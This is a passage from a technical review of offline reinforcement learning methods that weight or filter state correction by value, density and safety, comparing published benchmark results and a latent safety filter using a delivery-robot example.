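The company could fix this by having its drivers start on the ramp and get off it, which would add recoveries to the log for the value weights to emphasize. Without those recoveries, SCAS relies only on the Q-values to get the robot off the ramp, as plain state correction does.

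### Change in value and level of value

The target N* depends on the value of the next state, but the practical weight depends on how much the value changes over one step. At α = 5, a recovery from 0.1 to 0.6 has a weight of about 12, and a drop from 0.6 to 0.1 has a weight of about 0.08. A transition in which a robot keeps failing at a value of 0.1 has a weight of 1, the same as one in which it keeps driving safely at 0.9.

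The robot company's curb accidents show the problem with this. In that log, 100 robots had a wheel off the curb for five seconds before falling and 10 did for five seconds before being rescued, so 91 percent of the log lines with a wheel off the curb come from robots about to fall. Suppose the value of a state with a wheel off the curb is the share of robots that survived it, 10 in 110 or about 0.09, until the last step. Each fall and each rescue then contributes four steps with a weight of 1. The final step of a fall, where the value drops from 0.09 to 0, has a weight of 0.64, while the final step of a rescue, where it rises from 0.09 to 1, has the maximum weight of 50.

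The hundred falls now have a total weight of about 464 and the ten rescues 540, so the falls' share drops from 91 to 46 percent. This is an improvement, but 400 of the 464 comes from robots that were already in trouble and stayed there. If a push puts the new robot in the same position, the correction term still trains it, about half the time, to continue as those robots did.

Weighting by level, exp(αV(s′)), would reduce the falls' share to about 32 percent. But ordinary driving, with a value near 1, would then have a weight of 148 per line, about 36 times the average for lines with a wheel off the curb, so training would concentrate on robots that need no help. The change-based weight avoids this by dividing by exp(αV(s)), but it gives falls a larger share.

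The level of a state's value affects the weight slightly through discounting. When a step gives no reward, the value of a state is γ times the value of the expected next state, so the value rises by (1 − γ)V(s′) at each step. With γ = 0.99, the weight for steady progress is 1.05 at a value of 0.9 and 1.005 at a value of 0.1. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025), a paper on training language models, makes a similar point for the undiscounted case. If the only reward comes at the end, neighboring states before the end have equal optimal values. In tasks with this reward structure, nearly all SCAS weights are close to 1, so most of the correction is effectively unweighted.

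The weight also omits the reward received during the step, so at the end of a trip it can be high for a bad step and low for a good one. Suppose the reward is −50 when the robot tips over, and the value afterwards is 0 because the trip has ended. One second before an unavoidable fall, the state's value is −50. The step into the fall therefore raises the value by 50 points and gets the maximum weight. The step that completes a delivery lowers the value by 10 points and gets a weight of almost 0.

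A learned network might not assign exactly 0 to the states at the end of a trip, so how much this matters depends on the implementation. Rewarding the robot for every second it stays upright can also avoid the problem, because a fall ends those rewards and the value drops as it should.

### Luck and rare failures

In the ramp example, a state's value equals the chance of staying upright because the reward counts nothing else. With an ordinary reward, a high-value state can still be unsafe, like the earlier state with a value of 95 and a 5 percent chance of failure. SCAS has the same problem, and its exponential weighting can make it worse. At α = 5, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 50 points lowers a state's value by 0.005 and its weight by 2.5 percent, while a quicker route worth one extra point multiplies the weight by 148 before the maximum applies. The policy is therefore drawn toward a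 next state that is slightly faster but slightly more likely to lead to failure.

The exponential also favors risky actions when outcomes are random. Suppose half of the logged drivers at an icy spot drove across the ice. One in ten of them reached a state with a value of 1, and the rest slid into a state with a value of 0.1, so crossing has an average value of 0.19. The other half drove around the ice and always reached a state with a value of 0.5.

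At α = 5, the average weight is 0.1 × e^5 + 0.9 × e^0.5 = 16.3 for crossing and e^2.5 = 12.2 for driving around. If the policy can mix the two actions, it best matches N* by crossing the ice 57 percent of the time, and the robot then succeeds 32 percent of the time on average. Plain state correction would copy the drivers' even split and succeed 34.5 percent of the time, so the value weights make the result slightly worse. At α = 10, the policy crosses 94 percent of the time and succeeds 21 percent of the time.

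This happens because N* treats a lucky next state as something the policy could choose. No action on the ice reaches the good state more than one time in ten, but the target gives that state a much larger share. The exponential concentrates on the best outcomes, whereas Killian and colleagues' method for sepsis concentrates on the worst outcomes of a treatment. Averaging the value over outcomes before taking the exponential would avoid the problem. Crossing would then have a weight of e^0.95, or 2.6, and the policy would choose it 18 percent of the time. The policy's overall success rate would be 0.45.

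Jiang and colleagues make a related criticism of SCAS in their 2025 preprint on DASP. They argue that SCAS relies on the dynamics model to predict the next state accurately, which puts it at a particular disadvantage when the dynamics are random. For the robot on the ice, a model that predicts a single next state would predict a point between the far side and the spot where most robots end up, and perhaps no robot has ever been there.

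In the published version, Jiang and colleagues add that dynamics models are hard to learn from offline data and prone to compounding errors. The point about compounding errors is less convincing for SCAS, which predicts only one step ahead from states very close to logged ones. DASP also predicts the next state with its own networks before scoring that state's density, so it too faces the difficulty of learning dynamics from offline data.

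### How far the value estimates can be trusted

SCAS has the advantage that its weight uses only the values of logged states, since s and s′ come from the same logged transition. The weight therefore doesn't depend on value estimates for OOD states, which *Beyond Penalization* calls inherently unreliable.

But the value of a logged state depends on what the policy will do there, and that action may be missing from the log. Without online correction, overly optimistic Q-values for such actions are inevitable, according to *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Such an error inflates the estimated value of s′ and of every step that leads to it. Suppressing unfamiliar actions should reduce these errors, so one half of SCAS's correction term depends on the other for accurate values.

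The exponential amplifies any remaining errors in the value estimates. At α = 5, an error of 0.1 in the difference between two values changes their relative weight by a factor of 1.6, and an error of 0.4 changes it by a factor of 7.4. If the network estimates the ramp's value at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the robot returns to the ramp 55 percent of the time and falls 54 percent of the time, up from 21 percent with correct values. Underestimating the sidewalk's value by 0.4 has the same effect.

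A robot that chose between the two places by flipping a coin would fall 50 percent of the time. SCAS does better than this only if the estimated difference in value is at least 0.44, when the true difference is 0.8. If the network overestimates the ramp's value at, say, 1.0, ranking it above the sidewalk, the robot falls 85 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent under plain state correction. A larger α reduces falls when the ranking is correct and increases them when it is wrong.

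Places with few visits are more likely to be ranked wrongly. With 100 visits to the sidewalk, the measured success rate of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03. But if only two robots in the log used a narrow plank, and the true chance of staying upright on it is 50 percent, there is a 25 percent chance that both stayed upright and the plank has an apparent value of 1.0. At α = 5, each visit to the plank would then count as much as 90 visits to the ramp. Multiplying by the logged frequency reduces the influence of rare places, but the two lucky trips can still count as much as 180 trips on the ramp.

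Pessimism about unfamiliar actions is the usual remedy for overly optimistic value estimates. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that penalties can't always separate unreliable actions from good ones that are undersampled in the log. Too much pessimism can therefore limit how far the policy improves.

The effect of a penalty can also build up, because the training target for each state includes the estimate for the next one. Suppose each update lowers the estimate by 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the total error is about 0.10 at ten steps before the end of a trip and 0.95 at three hundred steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second error is about as large as the value itself.

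The change-based weight is little affected by accumulated bias because consecutive states have nearly the same bias, which mostly cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. In this example, the remaining error is at most 0.01, which changes the weight by no more than 5 percent. The whole error would affect a weight based on level. The bias does not cancel when it jumps between neighboring states, which could happen at the edge of the well-covered region, where s has many examples nearby and s′ has few.

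With sparse rewards, the errors that don't cancel can be larger than the signal. Steady progress at a value of 0.9 raises the value by only 0.009 per step, and a network can easily be wrong by 0.05 on the difference between two neighboring states. That error alone then moves the weight between about 0.8 and 1.3. *Supervised Optimism Correction* uses an auxiliary loss that pulls the values of neighboring states together and is intended to make value estimates more robust. In SCAS, such a loss would reduce the noise in the weights but also shrink the value differences they are supposed to reflect.

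If none of the logged robots completed a delivery and none fell, every state has a value of 0 and every weight is 1, so SCAS is the same as plain state correction with squared error. A log made by poor drivers can also give a place a low value because nobody tried the right action there. For example, if no driver braked on a ramp, SCAS would steer away from it even though it is safe for any robot that brakes. This error is cautious unless the alternative is more dangerous.

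An expert's log can cause the opposite error. At the loading dock, the expert's 40 successful stops make the position two meters from the edge look like a high-value state, although the new policy brakes too late to stop from there. Training is supposed to estimate the state's value under the new policy, but the log has no examples of late braking at the dock to learn from. If the estimate is too high, SCAS would assign a high weight to steps that lead to this position.

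### Later uses of value

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also use value estimates to decide how closely a policy should follow the log. They mostly change where in training the value is used.

*Beyond Penalization* presents DOSER, a method that judges an unfamiliar action by its predicted next state. To check whether that state is familiar, DOSER adds noise to it, reconstructs it with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise), and calls it unfamiliar if the reconstruction error is above a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. For familiar states only, DOSER then compares the state's value with that of the state predicted to follow the best familiar action, which it picks from ten samples of a model of the behavior policy.

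If the unfamiliar action leads to a value at least as high, DOSER classifies it as beneficial and gives it a bonus equal to the difference. Otherwise, it pushes the action's Q-value toward the task's lowest possible value, R_min/(1 − γ). For a delivery robot that can lose at most 50 points per step, with γ = 0.99, this minimum is −5,000.

SCAS compares the value after a logged step with the value before it, while DOSER compares two next states that the robot could reach from the same position. In a steadily failing stretch where every familiar action leads to a value of 0.1, SCAS gives the logged steps a weight of 1. DOSER can give a bonus of 0.5 to an untried action that leads back to a familiar state with a value of 0.6. But DOSER also labels an action beneficial there if it leads to a value of 0.15, so the label doesn't mean the action is safe.

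DOSER also learns values optimistically. It uses expectile regression to penalize underestimates more than overestimates. If underestimates count nine times as much, for example, the estimated value of crossing the ice in the earlier gamble is 0.55, although the average is 0.19. Good outcomes raise the estimate in the same way whether they came from a good action or from luck.

Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also oppose penalizing all unfamiliar actions alike. Their method, ADAC, evaluates these actions with a batch-optimal value function, roughly the best value that the logged data can support, and uses the resulting advantage to adjust the Q-function's updates. They report that, in a custom maze built to make its choices visible, ADAC identified and selected superior unfamiliar actions. Unlike SCAS, which uses value to decide where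 the robot should go after it has drifted, ADAC uses it to decide which actions to trust during training.

*Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) adjusts how closely the policy must follow the data in each state. A neural network sets the strength of this constraint based on the discrepancy between the dataset and the learned policy, whereas SCAS uses a fixed formula. The method can also apply the constraint only to a subset of the data with high rewards, so that low-quality data doesn't limit the policy. For the curb accidents, this selection could remove the steadily failing stretches that SCAS still weights at 1. It would keep the rescues if their trips ended in a delivery, but the policy would have little guidance in dangerous positions from which no logged trip did well.

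DASP is the only one of these methods that keeps state correction, and it uses density instead of value. Its correction term avoids errors in value estimates, but it can't distinguish the ramp from the sidewalk when both have enough data.

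## What the experiments show

In the example of the ramp and the sidewalk, a correction term that uses value does much better than one that uses density. Published scores, which measure rewards and not danger, only partly match this. SCAS outscores SDC and OSR, but DASP, whose correction term ignores value, outscores SCAS on simulated running robots and ties with it in mazes.

### The tasks and the normalized score

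All four methods were tested on the D4RL benchmark. In its locomotion tasks, three simulated robots earn rewards mainly for moving forward: HalfCheetah (a runner with a front leg and a back leg), Hopper (one leg) and Walker2d (two legs). Zhang and colleagues, who developed SDC, describe five logs for each robot. The random log comes from an untrained policy and the expert log from a fully trained one. The medium log comes from a policy that reached about a third of the expert's performance, and the medium-replay log contains everything the robot did while that policy was learning. The medium-expert log mixes medium and expert data equally. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and earns a reward only when it reaches the goal.

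Researchers usually report a normalized score:

score = 100 × (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

Here R is the policy's average total reward per trial, and the other two terms are the averages for a random policy and an expert. A policy that matches the expert scores 100, and a better one scores above 100.

Only Hopper and Walker2d have anything like a failure. If either robot falls, the trial ends and it loses the rewards it would have earned afterwards. HalfCheetah can flip onto its back, but its trial still runs to full length, so a flip only slows it down. In AntMaze, a robot that tips over and never reaches the goal gets the same zero reward as one that takes a wrong turn.

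Even for Hopper, the score doesn't show how often the robot falls. Suppose that in a trial of 1,000 steps, a random policy earns about 0 points and an expert earns 3,000. A policy that earns 1.5 points per step and never falls would then get the same score, 50, as one that earns 3 points per step and falls halfway through every trial.

### The effect of value weights in SCAS

Mao and colleagues compared SCAS with SDC and OSR on locomotion and AntMaze tasks. The locomotion scores total 810.1 for SCAS, 714.6 for SDC and 606.7 for OSR. On the six AntMaze tasks, the totals are 410.8, 289.2 and 185.2, or about 68, 48 and 31 per task.

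The totals don't show whether value weights caused SCAS's lead, because the methods also differ in their targets, their distance measures and their use of the CQL penalty. The amount of tuning may differ too.

Mao and colleagues' test of different α values comes much closer to isolating the effect of value-awareness. When α is 0, every weight is 1, so SCAS becomes plain state correction with the same networks, data and noise. SCAS performed best at α = 5 and worse at both 0 and 10. The gain over α = 0 is the best evidence in the four papers that using value in the correction term improves performance. The drop at α = 10 fits the earlier point that a larger α amplifies errors in the value estimates.

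However, changing α also changes the average weight. At the spot near the ramp, the average was 1 with α = 0 and 4.3 with α = 5, so the correction term would count more relative to the Q-value even if it ranked next states no better. Part of the gain could come from this stronger correction rather than from better ranking. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to find the best λ for each α.

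Mao and colleagues also plotted the states that SCAS visited on their map of the logged data. SCAS stayed within that data and avoided the low-value area. But the Q-value term also steers the policy away from that area, so the plot doesn't show how much of the avoidance comes from the weights.

Zhang and colleagues plotted 100,000 states from an SDC policy trained on HalfCheetah's medium-expert log. The states closely matched those in the log, while two methods that constrain only actions missed parts of the log and strayed outside it. This overlap doesn't mean that SDC visited the slow states as often as the log did. A policy that copied the log's even mix of medium and expert trials would score about 67, since the medium policy reached about a third of the expert's performance. SDC scored 101.3, so it must have run mostly at expert speed. The Q-values probably steered it toward the expert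 half of the log, as we would expect from the earlier argument about small noise.

Two other experiments by Mao and colleagues test whether state correction helps at all. In one, they removed a region of a maze from the training data, so a policy that enters it is outside dataset support. They compared SCAS there with typical offline methods, but not with SDC, OSR or SCAS at α = 0, so an advantage for SCAS would support state correction in general, with or without value weights.

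In the other experiment, they added random noise to the policy's actions during testing, which pushes the robot into states it didn't choose. They report that SCAS was more robust to this noise and attribute that to its state correction. The noise imitates a gust of wind or a slippery wheel better than the tiny perturbations in training. But they still measure performance by normalized score, so a policy could do well by recovering its speed quickly in most trials, even if it fell in the rest.

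### Higher scores without value weights

On 15 locomotion tasks, Jiang and colleagues report average scores of 89.0 for DASP, 86.2 for OSR-10 (OSR with ten Q-networks) and 76.3 for SCAS. DASP scored higher than SCAS on all 15. On AntMaze, DASP and SCAS effectively tied, with averages of 68.6 and 68.5, since DASP's scores on single mazes varied by about 3 to 9 points between training runs.

If value-aware correction were as important as the ramp example suggests, DASP should have done worse. One possible explanation is that DASP also uses value, through the separate Q-value term in its objective, so the comparison is between two ways of combining value with correction.

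The correction term seems to contribute little to DASP's lead over SCAS. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the term's weight from its best value to 0.01, DASP scored 66.0, 104.8 and 101.6 on the medium logs for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, while SCAS scored 46.6, 102.5 and 82.3. DASP's total lead on these logs fell from 56.2 points to 41.0, so nearly three quarters of it remained.

This does not explain why DASP does well with such a small correction term. DASP trains its Q-networks with the ordinary update and no penalty like CQL's. In the SDC paper, a standard online method trained this way on logs scored −4.3, 0.8 and 0.9 on the same three types of log. Either a density term with a weight of 0.01 is enough to suppress unfamiliar actions, or the implementation includes some other safeguard. A run with the weight set to 0 would help settle this, but the smallest weight in the published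 results is 0.01.

Other results in the DASP comparison also suggest that how a method learns its Q-values matters more than where it returns. EDAC uses many Q-networks to make its estimates pessimistic and has no state correction, yet it averaged 82.9, more than SCAS. On HalfCheetah's medium log, SDC, SCAS and CQL all scored about 47, while EDAC, OSR-10 and DASP scored between 65.9 and 70.4. HalfCheetah's trials never end early, so an advantage there can't come from falling less.

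About 91 percent of DASP's lead over SCAS comes from HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Hopper, the difference is about 3.5 points per task. The two methods score nearly the same on the expert logs for all three robots. DASP leads mostly on logs of weaker behavior, where a good score requires moving faster than the logged robots did. SCAS ties its policy more closely to individual logged steps, which may lower its scores on these logs.

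Tuning probably explains another part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues chose the weight of the density term for each robot by comparing test scores. On Walker2d's medium log, DASP scored 108.6 with a weight of 0.05, 100.0 with 0.1 and 104.7 with 0.5. Scores that fall and then rise probably reflect a good deal of chance, and choosing the highest of seven scores tends to overstate the result. Mao and colleagues used the same SCAS settings across tasks. They also tested a lightly tuned version, SCAS-ht, but the SCAS scores in the DASP comparison match the untuned version.

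Choosing settings by test score also conflicts with the purpose of offline learning. To find the best weight, a robot company would have to test seven versions of its policy on the sidewalk and risk falls.

The tie on AntMaze may have a simpler explanation. With a reward only at the goal, nearly all SCAS weights are close to 1 unless the rewards are rescaled, so value-aware correction is almost the same as plain correction. SCAS still scored much higher than SDC on AntMaze, which suggests that its other design choices matter.

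### How far the baselines can be trusted

Jiang and colleagues took some of the scores in their comparison from earlier papers. SDC's score on Hopper's medium-replay log is 48.2 in their table, as in the original SDC paper, but 94.8 in the table by Mao and colleagues. CQL's score on the same task rose from 48.6 in the SDC paper to 88.7 in both later tables, so the change isn't specific to SDC. The scores probably changed because D4RL's maintainers replaced the original logs. Mao and colleagues used version 2, while several baselines in the SDC paper came from the 2020 paper that introduced D4RL.

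The SCAS scores in the DASP paper add up to 809.9 on the 12 locomotion tasks that leave out the expert logs. This matches Mao and colleagues' total of 810.1, apart from rounding, so the totals on these tasks can be compared:

| Method | Locomotion, Mao and colleagues | Locomotion, Jiang and colleagues | AntMaze, Mao and colleagues | AntMaze, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDC | 714.6 | 725.9 | 289.2 | 289.2 |
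| OSR | 606.7 | 958.3 (OSR-10) | 185.2 | 385.7 |
| SCAS | 810.1 | 809.9 | 410.8 | 410.8 |
| DASP | not tested | 998.8 | not tested | 411.4 |

The discrepancy on Hopper has little effect on SDC's locomotion total. SDC gains 46.6 points on that task in the newer results but loses slightly more on the others, so its total falls by only 11 points. SCAS leads SDC in both comparisons.

SCAS's lead over OSR is much less certain. In the original OSR results, the version without ten Q-networks totals 830.1 on the same 12 tasks, 20 points above SCAS, but Mao and colleagues' own run of OSR totals only 606.7. That is also less than the 708.9 that CQL scores in the DASP paper, although OSR is CQL plus a correction term. Mao and colleagues used the official OSR code, but the public repository, *OSR*, has only a "demo v0.01" and lists the code for OSR-10 as coming soon. The demo may lack settings that produced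 the original results. The AntMaze scores are also hard to compare, because the OSR scores in the DASP paper are the original ones from version 0 of the mazes, while the SCAS scores are from version 2.

In the original OSR results, OSR-10 uses the same correction term as OSR but has ten Q-networks, and it scores 128 points more on the 12 tasks. That gap is larger than SCAS's lead over SDC, so we can't tell which correction term is better by comparing a method with many Q-networks to one with only a few.

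The SCAS scores were copied correctly, so borrowing them does not explain why DASP beat SCAS. The differences in Q-learning and tuning are a better explanation. Density-only correction could still be as good as value-aware correction on these tasks. A fair test would add each correction term to the same base method and tune both versions equally.

### Pushed robots and poor logs

The most direct tests of state correction start the robot outside the data or push it there. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on a small map where all logged trips started in one area, then started the test trips just outside that area, where the agent had to get around an obstacle. SDC did much better than CQL and another method that keeps actions close to the log. But nothing on the map was dangerous, so returning to the data carried no risk. The obstacle only blocked the agent, which lost only 0.1 points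 for each step it took to arrive.

Jiang and colleagues used a test designed for OSR, in which 5, 10 or 20 random actions knock a simulated robot off course before the policy resumes control. They trained the policies on medium logs. Averaged over the three robots and the three numbers of random actions, DASP scored 81.5, OSR-10 scored 81.3 and SDC scored 63.2. They did not test SCAS.

The methods start from different scores, so the percentage lost measures recovery better than the score after a push does. The DASP paper says it calculates the loss from the scores in its main comparison. This is true of OSR-10, but DASP's printed losses imply lower starting scores than those. Recalculating from the main scores raises DASP's average loss from the printed 13.0 percent to 15.5 percent, compared with 11.9 percent for OSR-10 and 14.1 percent for SDC. DASP's advantage after a push therefore comes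 from its higher score before the push, and it recovered no better than the older methods.

State correction seems to help against a push. In the original OSR tests, which used medium-expert logs, the strongest push reduced the Hopper score by 51.0 percent for CQL, 20.9 percent for SDC and 6.2 percent for OSR. But a lower score could result from falls or slower hopping. For example, when OSR-10 lost 10.2 percent after the strongest push in the later test, about one in ten robots may have fallen immediately, or all of them may have stayed up and hopped a little more slowly.

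Mixtures of random and expert data come closest to a log full of familiar but bad states. Zhang and colleagues built million-step logs with 50 to 90 percent of the steps taken from a random policy. With 90 percent random data, SDC scored 108.5 on Hopper, 70.2 on HalfCheetah and 26.8 on Walker2d, while CQL scored 102.2, 34.7 and 17.6. CQL did better on Walker2d with 60 percent random data, scoring 81.5 to SDC's 65.9.

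The Hopper result is evidence against a strong version of the argument that correction leads to danger. A hopper that moves at random falls quickly, so a log of mostly random data contains many falls. If a random trial lasts 20 steps and an expert trial lasts 1,000, a log with 900,000 random steps and 100,000 expert steps contains 45,000 random trials and 100 expert ones. At the starting position, 99.8 percent of the logged next states then come from robots that are about to fall. SDC's correction term favors those next states, but the trained policy still hopped about as well as an expert.

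This probably worked for two reasons. First, random and expert robots are in nearly the same position after a single step, so SDC's one-step target barely distinguishes them, and the Q-values can steer the policy toward the expert's actions. Second, once the robot is hopping like an expert, its nearest logged states are the expert's, so the random data does little harm unless a disturbance puts the robot near it. The ramp is different because robots return to it from places that good drivers also visit, which doesn't happen in the mixed logs.

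Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test and report that DASP did better than SDC, OSR and another offline method on all three robots. With 90 percent random data, DASP's score dropped the least on Hopper and Walker2d. They didn't include SCAS, so the test doesn't show whether value weights help when most of the log is poor, the case where they should be most useful.

### What the "unsafe" label measures

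One DASP experiment labels a trained policy's actions safe and random actions unsafe. The average density scores for safe and unsafe actions were 0.64 and 0.38 on HalfCheetah, 0.47 and 0.19 on Hopper, and 0.44 and 0.27 on Walker2d. When Jiang and colleagues used the simulator's true next states instead of the model's predictions, the scores were similar, which suggests the model predicts one step ahead well enough for this purpose.

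The HalfCheetah result shows that the score doesn't measure danger. HalfCheetah has no failure that ends a trial, yet the gap between its "safe" and "unsafe" actions (0.26) is about as large as Hopper's (0.28) and larger than Walker2d's (0.17). A fall would get a high score if the log contained enough similar lines, but the experiment includes no such case.

### Benchmarks that count violations

The experiments on SDC, OSR, SCAS and DASP all report rewards but not how often a robot fell after returning to the data. Falls would be fairly easy to measure in Hopper and Walker2d, because the simulator already ends a trial when the robot falls. Researchers could record how many trials ended early and how long after a push each one ended.

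Other offline benchmarks, including SafetyGymnasium, BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, label harm separately by giving each step a cost as well as a reward. A robot incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, for example, and a car when it collides. A policy has to earn rewards while keeping its total cost below a limit. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) tested its method, FASP, on all three benchmarks. FASP penalizes unfamiliar actions and unsafe actions as two separate groups, and it creates unfamiliar examples by perturbing generated data, much as state-correction methods perturb logged states. According to the paper, FASP learned policies that were safe and earned high rewards, while earlier methods were either too cautious or had trouble meeting the safety requirements.

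FASP's results show that offline RL researchers can measure safety and reward separately, but its experiments don't test whether returning to the data is dangerous, and total cost alone can't show this. Suppose two delivery robots each hit a pedestrian in 10 out of 100 trials, so they have the same total cost. One hits pedestrians while off its logged routes, and the other does so after returning to a crowded stretch of sidewalk that the log covers well. State correction would help the first robot but might be causing the second one's collisions.

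The benchmarks also don't test what a policy should do when every familiar action is dangerous. In their 2023 work on avoiding dead-ends, Zhang and colleagues argue that a recovery policy should then try an unknown action that may be safe. Their offline training method lets the policy choose such an action, whereas state correction would usually train it to follow a logged route. Comparing these approaches would require logs that cover some states well but include no safe action from them, along with a record of what happens when a policy takes an unlogged action there.

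## Testing for familiarity and for safety separately

A robot company can measure both how well its log covers a state and how likely the robot is to fail from that state. Plain state correction uses only coverage. Value-aware correction also ranks the covered states by reward, but the reward may not account for danger. Several recent methods measure coverage and danger separately and act on both.

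### Four kinds of state

In the delivery robot's neighborhood, both familiar and unfamiliar places can be safe or unsafe. Robots cross one stretch of sidewalk every day without falling, so it is familiar and safe. The steep ramp, where 810 of 900 logged visits ended in a fall, is familiar and unsafe. The footbridge that opened last week is unfamiliar and safe, and the railway embankment is unfamiliar and unsafe. A state counts as safe here if the robot's own policy would almost certainly avoid a failure from it, so a state from which only an expert could recover is unsafe.

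| Place | Familiar | Safe | Familiarity test alone | Safety test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk | yes | yes | accepts, correctly | accepts, correctly |
| Steep ramp | yes | no | accepts, wrongly | refuses, correctly |
| Footbridge | no | yes | refuses, wrongly | extrapolates |
| Railway embankment | no | no | refuses, correctly | extrapolates |

The safety test in the last column is a network trained on logged falls. Its training data include neither the footbridge nor the embankment, so its output there depends on how it generalizes. If it accepts both as it would ordinary pavement, the robot drives onto the tracks.

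Suppose the robot meets 1,000 situations: 850 familiar and safe, 50 familiar and unsafe, 70 unfamiliar and safe, and 30 unfamiliar and unsafe. A familiarity test accepts 50 unsafe situations and refuses 70 safe ones. A safety test that is perfect on familiar situations and accepts all unfamiliar ones accepts 30 unsafe situations and refuses no safe ones. Requiring a situation to pass both tests excludes every unsafe one, but still refuses the same 70 safe ones as the familiarity test alone.

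### A filter with two failure sets

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that requires both familiarity and safety. It checks each action a task policy proposes and either allows it or replaces it with an action from a backup policy. The task policy can be a trained network or a person with a joystick.

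UNISafe uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent and predicts how an action will change the latent. Seo and colleagues train the model on a fixed log in which every moment is labeled for visible failures, such as a collapsed tower. A classifier learns from these labels to assign each latent z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if z is a failure.

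The margin describes only the present, so they also compute a safety value:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }, where the maximum is over the robot's possible actions and z′ is the next latent.

V is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it always takes the best available action. Suppose the margins along its best route are 0.4 now, 0.2 at the next step and −0.1 after that. V is already −0.1 because the robot can no longer avoid failing, even though it is still upright. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so later gains can offset a fall. They cannot offset a fall in V because it records only the lowest margin.

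Seo and colleagues train with a discounted version of this formula, raising γ from 0.85 to 0.9999. By the end, a failure 300 steps away keeps about 97 percent of its weight, whereas it would keep about 5 percent at γ = 0.99.

The world model's predictions can be wrong where it has no data. In one example, a simulated car drives at constant speed and has to avoid a rectangle that no logged car had entered. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot outside the rectangle. The predicted state was both safe and familiar, so testing it would not have revealed the error. Seo and colleagues instead test the transition, meaning the latent and action that produced the prediction.

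They train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent as a bell curve, and measure how much the predictions differ using the Jensen-Rényi divergence. This is the entropy of all the predictions combined minus the average entropy of the individual ones. Suppose two networks predict positions 4 centimeters apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter. The divergence is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two such networks. If each standard deviation is 10 centimeters, the divergence is only 0.02, because both predictions are wide and mostly overlap. A robot on ice that the dataset covers well therefore gets a low score, even though no one can predict exactly where it will slide.

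With u as this uncertainty and ε as a threshold, the two failure sets are

known failures: ℓ(z) < 0; OOD failures: u > ε.

Seo and colleagues combine the two tests in a single margin, min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }, where κ is a positive constant, and compute V from it. The filter then avoids any state from which the robot would be forced into a state that fails either test. For example, it would stop the robot from starting down a slope that leads only to an unlogged lane.

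To choose ε for a task with stacked blocks, they set aside 100 logged trajectories. For each one, they find the level that 95 percent of its uncertainty scores stay below, and they set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. For a new trajectory from the same source, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the uncertainty score stays below ε for at least 95 percent of the steps.

This procedure, called conformal prediction, limits false alarms on familiar data. It doesn't guarantee that the filter detects unfamiliar transitions, because the calibration set contains none.

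### How the filter performed

Seo and colleagues could check the UNISafe filter exactly on the simulated car because they could compute which states were safe. They first trained it on 1,000 trajectories that never entered the failure zone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones, was 0.94. A test based only on the density of the predicted latent scored 0.77, and one based on the density of latent and action together scored 0.92. The 0.77 score matters for DASP, which also judges an action by how well the predicted next state fits the data.

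The threshold matters too. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced UNISafe's balanced accuracy to 0.71, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced it to 0.90.

In the experiment on dataset size, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 expert trajectories that stayed clear of every unsafe state and added different numbers of random trajectories, some of which ended in failure. They compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, an otherwise similar filter that uses only the known failures:

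| Random trajectories added | Unsafe share of the data | Balanced accuracy, LatentSafe | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without any logged failures, LatentSafe did no better than chance. When 9 percent of the data was unsafe, the two filters were equally accurate, so the uncertainty test helped only when the log contained few failures. A safety test needs to learn from the same logged failures that mislead plain state correction.

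The advantage in accuracy also affected only a small part of the car's driving. With 50 random trajectories, the two backup policies performed almost equally well from about 10,000 safe starting states, with UNISafe keeping the car safe from 97 percent of them and LatentSafe from 98 percent. From 181 difficult starts, where the car was pointed at the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe in 82 percent of cases and LatentSafe in 63 percent.

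In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter 1,000 times with the same task policy:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe (known failures only) | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
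| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting noise as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with LatentSafe, but it replaced five times as many actions and left 8 percent of the attempts unfinished. The last row shows why Seo and colleagues separate noise from disagreement. A filter that treats a noisy outcome as unfamiliar prevents a few more failures but leaves more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

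They also trained a task policy offline with a reward that fell as uncertainty rose. The policy failed in 63 percent of attempts, and in 95 percent when they varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced these figures to 26 and 36 percent. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not a failure set. But they report only one penalty strength, and another might have worked better.

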